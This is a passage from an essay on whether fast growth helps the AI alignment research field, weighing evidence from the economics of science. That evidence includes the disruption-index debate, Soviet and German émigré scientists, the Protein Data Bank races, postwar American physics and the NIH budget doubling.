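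Total output still rose. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip about a million times, and the twentieth adds about half a million times as many as the first. Today's researchers are far more productive than their predecessors in transistors added, and less productive only in percentage growth, the measure economists usually use. In Charles Jones's formula for new knowledge, these figures give a φ of about 0.8 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, which means that earlier discoveries helped with later ones, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

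The right measure of progress in alignment depends on what the field has to do. If it faces a fixed list of problems, solving the same number each year is steady progress. If its methods must keep up with AI systems whose abilities grow by some percentage a year, percentage growth is the better measure. The chip industry responded to falling research productivity by hiring more people, and chips kept improving, which suggests that an alignment field of fixed size would fall behind. Bloom's results therefore support the case for recruitment at least as much as the case against it.

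Other economists dispute that ideas are becoming scarcer. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had increased. Firms that patented more still became more productive by about as much as before, but the part of their growth unconnected with patents had shrunk. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can patent smaller ones. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which used US Census Bureau data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, measured productivity directly and also found that the returns to research had risen sharply. It attributes flat overall growth to firms increasingly making each other's technology obsolete. This is less of a problem in alignment, because researchers can usually build on a better method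 found at another organisation.

### The burden of knowledge

Productivity might also fall because each generation has more to learn. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, made this case in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, people must study longer or learn a narrower subject before they can add to it. Longer study leaves less of a career for research, and narrower experts can do less alone, so they need teams. In a 2005 working paper with the same title, Jones tested six predictions of this model on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six.

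This mechanism depends on how much is known in a field, and the number of researchers affects it only through what they discover. Much less is known in alignment than in physics, which is one reason a newcomer can reach the frontier in months. Wentworth's demand for something like a physics postdoc would impose a much heavier burden, because researchers would also have to learn an older science.

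The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* objects that a new theory often makes old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers who adopted elliptical orbits no longer needed the system of circles their predecessors had learned. This is encouraging for a pre-paradigmatic field, where much of what newcomers now study may turn out to be unnecessary. But a new theory helps the people who come after the discovery more than the person who makes it. Kepler worked through models built with the old devices before he found the ellipse.

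### Team size and the disruption index

Much of the recent argument about whether science is slowing down relies on a single measure. The disruption index, also called the CD index, is meant to distinguish work that replaces what came before from work that builds on it. For any paper, count the later papers that fall into three groups:

- F cite the paper but nothing in its reference list.
- B cite both the paper and something in its reference list.
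- R cite something in its reference list but not the paper itself.

The index is then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The disruption score, D, runs from −1 to 1. A paper with a positive score counts as disruptive, and one with a negative score as developing existing work. If 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, D is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. The score is based on the assumption that people who stop citing a paper's sources no longer need them.

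In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to the work of more than 50 million teams. Small teams' work tended to score as disruptive, and large teams' work as developing existing ideas. They thought science needed both. *Nature* published the study in 2019, and its finding became one of the most cited about scientific teamwork.

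In October 2026 Huang and Xie, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argued that the pattern came mostly from the length of reference lists. Large teams cite more papers, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper citing theirs will also share at least one of its references, which moves the later paper from F to B. A longer list also increases R. In their data, the average index turned negative at about 11 references and levelled off just below zero beyond about 30. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, large teams came out as more disruptive. They also devised an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, and large teams scored higher on that too.

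Lingfei Wu, who had worked on the original study, replied the same month with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms close to absolute zero. Physicists had just produced it in rubidium, and this paper did so in sodium, with a condensate over a hundred times larger. The old index gives the paper −0.55, which seems right for work that extended a discovery, but the new one gives it +0.61. The new index averages scores across all of a paper's references. Most references have few citations, and one with fewer than half as many as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, so the one predecessor that matters has little effect on the average. The old index classed 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing, and the new one classed 106 of those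 as disruptive.

This is a convincing objection to the new index, but it doesn't apply to the deletion experiment, which used the old one. Lin and colleagues answered that experiment by comparing papers with the same number of references, and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developing work. Both results could be right, since one concerns the average paper and the other the most extreme 5%. The effect of team size is small in any case. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, studied 7.8 million articles and found that team size accounted for a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, and that the direction of the effect changed at eight authors.

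The finding by Wu, Wang and Evans is also about team size rather than field size. Even if it were entirely right, it would, like Brooks's law, only be a reason to keep teams small.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the same index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and argued that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. According to The Economist, their finding came up in congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials.

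Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents when they removed those with the maximum score of 1. If a database lists a paper or patent as having no references, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it that score. Such entries became rarer over time. A bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 top-scoring papers and 142,000 patents off the graphs in the 2023 study, although they remained in the calculations. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

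*Nature* published the critique and a reply to it in August 2026. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where most of the critics work, announced that correcting the errors removes "almost the entire decline". The critics were more cautious in the published title than in the preprint's, claiming only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk give a longer version of the reply. They point out that the 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, whereas the original study had mainly used Web of Science. Web of Science had correctly recorded the references of 45 of the 48 papers found in both. About a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, and included editorials, obituaries and 24 *Curious George* picture books. Park and colleagues then ran the critics' own statistical model, which accounts for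 missing references, on the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

Missing references therefore probably explain only part of the decline. Changes in how scientists cite could explain the rest. Petersen and colleagues note that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer reference lists increase R, which pushes the index towards zero whether or not research has changed. After controlling for citation habits, they found a slight rise in disruptiveness from 2005 to 2015. Park's group replies that the decline persists in a version of the index without R, but Petersen thinks longer lists can explain that too.

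Evidence that doesn't use citations matters more here. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that by 2010 their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. But Park's own collaborators compiled the list, and many of the studies apply the same index to overlapping databases, so they provide far fewer than 105 independent confirmations.

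The exceptions are more relevant to alignment because several are young or fast-changing fields. One study on the list found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, as many people were entering the field. If rapid growth always made a field more conservative, AI should have been among the worst cases. Another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades, so the evidence for AI is mixed.

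### What carries over to alignment

Alignment is a tiny field by the standards of these studies. The 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ten conferences in 2025 would put it near the bottom of Chu and Evans's range, where rankings change freely and papers take years to become famous. If the field grew tenfold in ten years, about the pace of McAleese's headcount, the year-to-year correlation of its top papers would rise by about 0.15, based on Chu and Evans's estimates for size and age together. Starting from 0.25, it would reach 0.40, still far below the 0.74 of the largest fields. But if the number of safety papers keeps doubling every year, it will pass 10,000 a year in about three years.

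What researchers read may matter more than their field's official boundary. An alignment researcher who tries to follow all of machine learning already works in a large field, since the same ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025. Slower recruitment into alignment would hardly reduce the number of papers that researcher has to follow.

None of these studies can fully separate the effects of growth from those of maturity. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million preprints, found that fields tend to begin with small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds. A field's size, age, team structure and mix of people therefore change together. Success also attracts people, so a field may be large because it found a productive set of ideas, in which case it is reasonable to cite those ideas heavily. Alignment researchers who regret that their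 field has no paradigm should want some of its papers to become lasting references, though there is a risk that the field will settle on the wrong ones.

Chu and Evans's figures also don't support the critics' strongest claim, that growth can reduce the amount of good work. They estimated what share of a field's papers would rank in the top 5% of all papers for disruption, and multiplying that share by the number of papers gives a rough total:

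| Papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a duplication exponent of about 0.4. Returns diminish steeply, from one highly disruptive paper in 11 in the smallest field to one for every 375 extra papers when a field goes from 10,000 papers to 100,000. The total still rises, and if longer reference lists lowered the scores in the larger fields, as they may have, it rises faster than these figures show. One of the studies in the 2026 list found a similar pattern over time. The share of papers with a positive index fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

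Funding many more scientists is poor value if the total stays the same, and a funder might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. But to tell whether the extra scientists helped, hindered or made no difference, researchers would need cases where the number of scientists changed for reasons unrelated to the state of their science, such as a war or a wave of emigration.

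## Natural experiments with arriving, departing and competing scientists

A purge or a political collapse can move scientists for reasons unrelated to how well their field is doing, so what happens next is better evidence of cause than a trend is. Economists call such events natural experiments. Two examples are the Nazi expulsion of Jewish professors, which brought chemists to the United States, and the fall of the Soviet Union, which brought mathematicians.

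These studies usually compare the change in a group that the event affected with the change in a similar group that it hardly affected. If both groups were publishing less anyway, the comparison removes the shared decline. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the event. It can mislead if the event also changes the comparison group, for instance because people pushed out of one speciality take up another.

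The effect of newcomers on a field's output has three parts:

gain = N − C + E

N is what the newcomers produce. C is the work that the newcomers keep people already in the field from doing, an effect economists call crowding out. E is the work of other people the newcomers attract or train. Newcomers add to the field if N and E together exceed C. The studies below measure different parts of this sum, which probably explains some of their disagreement.

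### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

From the late 1930s Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian, and the authorities opened their letters to foreign colleagues. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet authors wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

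In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran studied 29,392 American mathematicians who had published before 1990. They calculated how closely the mix of fields in each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, then compared how output changed after 1992 for mathematicians with high and low overlap.

American mathematicians had something to learn from the Soviet arrivals. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Yet the Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published less. A mathematician whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly (a correlation of 1) wrote 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with a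 correlation of 0. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician wrote.

The often-quoted loss of a third applies to a perfect match, which hardly anyone had. By the same arithmetic, the average correlation of 0.09 among Americans who supervised doctoral students implies a loss of about 3%. Most people's losses were slight, though a minority suffered severe ones.

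The losses fell mainly on young mathematicians. Among those with less than ten years' experience, a perfect match between their research topics and Soviet ones tripled the rate at which they stopped publishing for good. The effects on older mathematicians were much smaller. Mathematicians who had worked on Soviet-style topics also changed employers more often, and those who left a university that hired an émigré typically went to a far less productive one. The estimated losses were, if anything, larger for 2000 to 2008 than for the 1990s, perhaps because people who leave research for a few years rarely get back in.

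In the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, the number of papers that reached the top 10% by citations also fell by nearly a fifth. The estimates for the top 1% are too imprecise to show whether that number changed, which matters if progress depends on a handful of excellent ideas. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré escaped the decline, but they did not produce more highly cited papers than before. The émigrés presumably chose capable partners, so these Americans were not a random group.

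The effect on students was also mixed. Émigrés' own doctoral students later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only 3% of students had an émigré supervisor, and students of Americans whose research interests resembled the Soviets' did worse. Borjas and Doran estimate that the losses outweighed the gains.

### Did American mathematics grow?

To find out what happened to total output, Borjas and Doran forecast in two ways how many papers a year American mathematicians would have written without the influx. One forecast extended each mathematician's career path from before 1992. The other used the comparison between mathematicians with more and less overlap.

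| Papers a year | 1992–1999, from earlier careers | 1992–2008, from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Written by the Americans already there | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by the émigrés in the US | 371 | 433 |
| Difference between actual total and forecast | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence of a large increase. But the two forecasts imply different amounts of crowding out. Americans lost 1.6 papers for each one an émigré wrote under the first forecast, and about a third of a paper under the second. The first estimate includes the effects of any other setbacks in the 1990s, such as the slight fall in federal money for mathematics. The second has a 95% range from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610, which is consistent with the émigrés having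 displaced as many papers as they wrote, or none.

Total citations show the same pattern, with a small gain that could be due to chance. The calculation also leaves out part of E, because it covers only Americans who had begun publishing before 1990. It excludes, for example, a student who entered the field in 1995 because of a Soviet lecturer. The separate evidence on students suggests that including them wouldn't have produced a clear gain in the total, but even together the two calculations are incomplete.

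### How much depended on fixed posts and pages

The job market was unusually rigid. American mathematics departments that award PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994, and the number fell at the leading departments. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American posts, but all of them refused.

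Borjas and Doran, in *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), give a model that shows why this matters. Suppose the number of mathematicians grows by m per cent. Let e be the percentage by which everybody's output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and let s be the share of output that depends on posts, computers and other resources. In the simplest version, each mathematician's productivity changes by

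(e − s) × m per cent while resources stay fixed, and

e × m per cent once resources have grown in step.

With invented values of 0.2 for e and 0.3 for s, a 10% influx at first makes each mathematician 1% less productive than before the influx, then 2% more productive once the number of posts has caught up. Even in the first stage, the field's total output rises by about 9% because there are 10% more people. Total output would stay flat only under a harsher assumption, such as that mathematicians without research posts produce nothing, which may have been nearly true of American mathematics in the 1990s.

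Evidence from other countries partly supports this explanation. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those whose work overlapped with the Soviets' tended to lose more where more émigrés arrived and where local mathematicians competed for space in international journals. But ten countries is a small sample, and the pattern is much weaker across all 26 that Borjas and Doran examined. Israel took in émigrés equal to 12% of its mathematicians, compared with 1.5% in the United States on the same count, but its estimated loss was only about half the American one and may have been zero.

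The number of posts in alignment is not fixed in this way, since McAleese found that the number of technical organisations was growing by 24% a year. Money could relieve competition for posts, but it would do less about another limit that Borjas and Doran mention, on how much new work a field's leading researchers can read and use. Habryka had similar worries, as did Chu and Evans.

### The ideas without the people

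Soviet mathematics also reached countries that few Soviet mathematicians moved to. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) used this to test Benjamin Jones's idea that people need larger teams when there is more to know. It compared the three subfields of pure mathematics where the Soviets had been strongest with the three where they had been weakest, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author.

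| Average authors per paper | 1970–1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-strong subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Soviet-weak subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 |

Teams grew everywhere, but after adjustment they grew about 8% more in the Soviet-strong subfields. The gap had been stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990. Authors there also became more specialised, working on about 7% fewer topics than expected from the change in the other subfields. The result is no longer statistically significant when Agrawal and colleagues rank all 33 subfields instead of comparing only the extremes.

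Mathematicians might also have teamed up because jobs had become scarce. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals in Japan, where hardly any émigrés went, and found the same pattern. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), reports that the effect did not correlate with the local number of Soviet scholars. So the new knowledge seems to have changed how people worked even where few competitors arrived.

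This complicates the story about American mathematicians, since some of them may have published less because they had more to learn. It also means that papers per person can fall while the work improves, since larger teams may be taking on harder problems.

### Émigré chemists and American patents

The best-known example of an influx of scientists that helped comes from chemistry. In April 1933 the new German government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were "not of Aryan descent", including university staff. By 1941 the order had removed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States.

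In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied American patenting in 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. Chemists who emigrated to the United States had patents in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the other classes.

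To check whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to take off, Moser and colleagues predicted the affected classes from the work that all the dismissed chemists had done before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for the American market. The estimated effect rose from 31% to 71%. They think the simple comparison understates the gain because American anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he looked too Jewish. The effect shrinks most when they allow each class its own pre-1933 trend, so part of the 31% may reflect growth that was already under way.

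The gain came from new inventors who moved into those classes, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Chemists who had already been patenting there did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors also patented more. A study that followed only established chemists, as Borjas and Doran followed established mathematicians, would have missed most of the benefit.

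The two cases came out differently for other reasons too. Patents don't compete for limited space as journal articles do, and American chemical companies could hire more chemists when the work was profitable. The émigrés were also very few, and their own American patents peaked at roughly ten a year. Their case is evidence of what a small number of excellent teachers and collaborators can start, but it doesn't show that a large influx would have done proportionately more.

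### The people who stayed behind

If arriving scientists crowd others out, departing ones should make room for those who stay, and this happened in the former Soviet Union. About a tenth of active mathematicians left, and Borjas and Doran found that when 10% of the people in a mathematician's specialities emigrated, those who remained published 7 to 8% more. They also published more in leading international journals, so the space freed in Russian journals can't be the whole reason.

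Emigrants are not a random sample, and the best people in a speciality may have left because it was doing badly. To address this, Borjas and Doran used surnames to estimate which mathematicians were Jewish. Soviet anti-Semitism and Israel's willingness to admit Jewish immigrants gave these mathematicians reasons to leave that were unrelated to the state of their research.

Losing a co-author made no clear difference to how much the average mathematician published, but the 5% with the most distinguished co-authors published 8% less for every 10% of those co-authors who left. Losing colleagues in the same department had no consistent effect.

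*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) found something similar among physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It used the Nazi dismissals to measure how losing good colleagues affected those who kept their posts. Professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their department. Doctoral students, who did not yet have a network outside the university, did much worse in a weakened department.

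The departments themselves suffered for a long time. Moser and colleagues, summarising Waldinger's later work, say this was because the universities' later hires were weaker, not because those who stayed lost inspiration. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl report the reverse case, in which a university department hires a star. Its existing members don't publish more overall, since colleagues in related areas publish more and others publish less. The main benefit is that the department then recruits better people.

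Both findings bear on the worry that newcomers take up the time of alignment's best researchers. A senior researcher's presence seems to help students and close collaborators a great deal, but to do little for established colleagues who work nearby. If that holds in alignment, time spent on newcomers is not obviously a waste of talent, but the benefit depends on working closely with them. A programme that gives each newcomer a few short meetings with a famous mentor may produce little of that benefit.

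### What happens after a star dies

A small group of leading researchers can also keep useful people out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined subfields of the life sciences after an eminent scientist died young. The star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more (8.6% more on average, according to an earlier version of the paper). Many of these scientists were new to the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

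Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader is alive. Outsiders who expect a hard reception, or who think the leader will make the discovery before them, may just work on something else, even if nobody would block their papers or grants. But in the earlier version of the paper, they also found intellectual, social and resource barriers, and outsiders entered only the subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas. The leader's death was apparently not enough to bring outsiders in where established researchers remained in control.

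These findings are evidence against Habryka's argument that growth reduces variety. In these subfields the pressure to conform came from an established core, and variety increased when new people got in. The findings also count against the common practice of expanding a field by training newcomers under the same few mentors. Those newcomers would be like the star's collaborators, whereas the new ideas in Azoulay's data came from people who had not collaborated with the star. This favours Wentworth's proposal for a mostly separate community of physicists over a larger fellowship programme with the same mentors.

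This doesn't show that fields do better without their leaders. Highly cited work isn't always better, and the additional papers by outsiders have to make up for those the star and the star's collaborators would have written. The outsiders were also working scientists who had their own methods and could test unfamiliar ideas in the laboratory. Wentworth thinks such testing is a weak safeguard for alignment's most dangerous problems.

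### Crowded problems

Newcomers can also change how carefully people work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. The archive provides objective measures of each structure's quality, which few fields have.

Their argument starts with a scientist deciding how long to work on a project. More time makes the result better, but it also gives a rival the chance to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists can be expected to rush the work that matters most.

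More competition can lead a team to publish inferior work sooner. Suppose a team can publish now and earn 70 points of credit, or spend another year on the work and earn 100, but only 50 if a rival publishes during that year. With one rival who has a 20% chance of finishing, waiting earns 90 points on average, so the team waits. With five such rivals working independently, the chance that none of them finishes drops to 33% and waiting earns 66 on average, so the team publishes now.

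The data fit this account. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and less well. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also lower quality, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

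This isn't a natural experiment in the same sense as the others, because no outside event sent scientists to some proteins and not to others. It also concerns crowding on a particular problem, which can happen in a field of any size. If a growing field spreads over more problems, each one won't necessarily become more crowded. Wentworth's claim that newcomers to alignment arrive with the same few ideas is the reason to expect that they won't spread out.

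The rush also depends on how much a team loses by coming second. In the invented example, if the beaten team still got 90 points, waiting would always be the better choice, however many rivals there were. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped!* that real races in structural biology are not winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This penalty was evidently still enough to make people hurry. Alignment's funders and employers could lower the penalty further by giving credit for replications and for slower, more thorough versions of published work. That would be easier than limiting the number of researchers, and would help even if the field stopped growing.

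### When newcomers crowd out and when they add

| Event | Who did less, or worse, work | Where the gains came from |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians reach the US | Americans in the same specialities, mainly young ones | The émigrés and their students, with no clear rise in the total |
| Soviet mathematicians leave home | Those who lost eminent co-authors | Those who lost rivals |
| German chemists reach the US | No group that Moser and colleagues report | New inventors in the émigrés' fields |
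| German universities dismiss scientists | Doctoral students, and departments that then hired less well | None reported |
| A star life scientist dies | The star's collaborators | Outsiders with different knowledge |
| Many teams pursue one protein | The competing teams, who rushed | Earlier results |

Crowding out was worst where newcomers did the same work as existing researchers and the number of positions did not rise. The clearest gains came where newcomers brought knowledge that the field lacked and others could follow them into it. Soviet mathematicians also brought a great deal of new knowledge, so novelty alone was not enough. Funding for more people to use that knowledge seems to have mattered too.

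On this evidence, a physicist who enters alignment research with separate funding and a method unfamiliar to the field is more likely to add to it than the fiftieth applicant for a place on one interpretability team. That applicant may still be worth hiring if the team can expand, but otherwise will mostly take a place that someone else would have filled.

The studies provide much less evidence about dilution. The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to America published four times as many papers after 1992 as the average American mathematician, and the German chemists had held university posts. Where these newcomers crowded people out, they did so by being better than their competitors. The typical recruit to alignment is a student or recent graduate, who is unlikely to take a senior researcher's job but needs far more teaching than a Moscow professor did. Alignment's influx is also much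 larger relative to the size of the field. The 336 mathematicians who came to the United States equalled about 1% of those already there, while technical AI safety has been adding over 20% to its staff every year.

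## Fields that expanded quickly

Several sciences have grown about as fast as alignment is growing now, and some, like alignment, took in mostly students and recent graduates. Their histories are weaker causal evidence than natural experiments, because each happened once and much else changed at the same time. But they include details that paper counts leave out, such as how teachers responded to full classrooms and what happened when funding stopped.

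### American physics after 1945

In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) found that the number of new physics PhDs in the United States doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, growing about 50% a year. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. The number of universities awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

The growth coincided with a change in how physicists taught quantum mechanics. The theory gives only the probabilities of different outcomes, and physicists have never agreed on what this implies about the world. In the 1930s American teachers treated that question as part of the subject. J. Robert Oppenheimer spent nearly a fifth of his lectures at Berkeley on it, and examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students what the equations meant. By the mid-1950s standard calculations had largely replaced such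 questions.

In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) compared lecture notes from large and small graduate courses on quantum mechanics in the 1950s. Where classes were three times as large, teachers spent about a fifth as much of the course on conceptual questions. Lothar Nordheim, with a dozen students at Duke, spent two lectures on a single experiment that shows how strange the theory is. Freeman Dyson, with nearly three times as many at Cornell, told his class he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy". Calculations are easier to set and mark for a hundred people than essays. Of the 6,261 homework problems in American graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics from 1949 to 1979, only about a tenth required students to discuss anything in words.

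Class size may not be the cause. Other historians have suggested that physicists picked up the habit of calculating first on wartime projects, where they had no time for philosophy. In a lecture to MIT students, Kaiser (2020) answered that some veterans of those projects, including Nordheim, went on teaching the old way. He also found that the kind of course people had taken did not predict whether they later worked in industry. He told the students to take his exact ratios with "grains of salt". The best evidence for his explanation is that the change reversed after enrolments collapsed around 1970, although the culture of American universities was also changing in those years. Textbooks with long lists of discussion questions appeared, and in 1972 Stanford put short-answer or essay questions into 40% of the problems on its main graduate exam, nearly double the share of the previous decade.

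Growth also influenced what physicists worked on. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist, although the head of department considered his research and teaching more than adequate. His subject was too abstruse to provide thesis topics for the department's 200 or more graduate students, who needed substantial problems that they could solve in a reasonable time. Alignment programmes face this pressure more strongly, because a fellow with ten weeks needs a more manageable problem than a doctoral student does.

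Kaiser denies that physics was dumbed down. Students in the 1950s and 1960s could solve problems that would have defeated leading physicists a decade or two earlier, and their generation built most of the standard model of particle physics. Richard Feynman told his graduate students that questions of interpretation "are not necessary for the further development of physics". He was mostly right about the physics of his time, because calculations that ignored those questions still agreed with experiment. But physicists lost something by neglecting them. According to MIT News, some of the key advances in understanding entanglement, a quantum link between distant particles, came from marginal physicists after the job market collapsed. They had no fast-track careers to protect and could study what they liked. Experiments on entanglement later won a Nobel Prize and led to new kinds of cryptography.

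The same neglect would be tolerable in alignment only if the field's conceptual questions can wait. Wentworth thinks these questions are the main problem. If so, a generation of researchers who are excellent at experiments but have no time for concepts would be much worse for alignment than it was for physics.

### A shortage that turned into a glut

The case for training so many physicists relied partly on a misused statistic. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, published a study of Soviet education that seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. DeWitt included warnings about the figure, but officials and journalists left them out. The ratio covered engineering, agriculture and health, but not science or mathematics. DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one in physics.

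After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, physicists repeated the ratio in speeches and on the radio. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it without knowing where it came from. In 1958, Congress passed a law that funded about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were awarding only 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

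Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble. It burst when the Defense Department began to doubt the value of funding basic research, the government ended draft deferments for students, and budgets fell. In 1971 the American Institute of Physics had 1,053 people registered with its placement service and 53 jobs to offer them. By 1980 the number of new physics PhDs had fallen 47% from its peak, compared with 8% for all subjects.

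In 1986 the director of the National Science Foundation and his colleagues began to warn that the United States would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Their forecast considered only supply, not demand. Enrolments rose, the Cold War ended, and unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with PhDs reached double figures. A National Research Council panel later concluded that nobody had ever accurately forecast the demand for scientists.

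Supporters of alignment recruitment also cite simple ratios, such as the number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and comparisons with projects like Apollo. Such figures may show that a problem deserves more people, but the physicists of 1965 also needed to know whether anyone would pay them in five years, and these figures don't predict that.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

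The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of American biomedical research. Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen put the increase at 66%, or about 12% a year, after accounting for the rising price of research. They saw no dramatic increase in high-quality work. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories continued its steady rise.

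*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) tested two opposite predictions about how more government funding affects postdocs, who have a doctorate and a temporary research job. The money might make each postdoc more productive by paying for better equipment, or less productive because laboratories would hire weaker people and spend time training them. Surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 showed that postdocs stayed longer in their temporary jobs but published about as much as before.

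This is mild evidence against dilution, because if the number of postdocs rises and each publishes as much as before, total output rises in proportion. However, the surveys measured the number of papers, not their quality, and the last survey was in the final year of the doubling, before many new projects could have produced results.

The serious trouble came when growth stopped. Congress froze the NIH budget after 2003, and by Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, inflation left it worth 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004 on the consumer price index, and the loss was larger on an index of research costs. Laboratories had hired and universities had admitted more students expecting funding to keep growing. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, about 60,000 people applied for project grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who received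 one stayed at about 27,500, so the share of applicants who were funded fell from 46% to 31%.

Scientists responded by writing more proposals, and by 2007 a successful applicant was submitting about two for every award. Freeman and Van Reenen feared that the competition would also push people towards safe, fashionable topics. Although growth might have encouraged researchers to take risks, the scarcity that followed made a larger group of people more cautious.

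They explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in machinery. A field hires people to replace those who leave and to grow. When growth stops, hiring for growth ends at once. Take a field of 600 researchers that grows by 21% a year, as McAleese estimates for technical AI safety, and suppose that 5% leave each year. It hires 126 people to grow and 30 to replace those who leave, or 156 in all. If funding levels off, it hires only 30. Hiring falls by four fifths although nobody has cut the budget, and many people already in training can't find jobs in the field.

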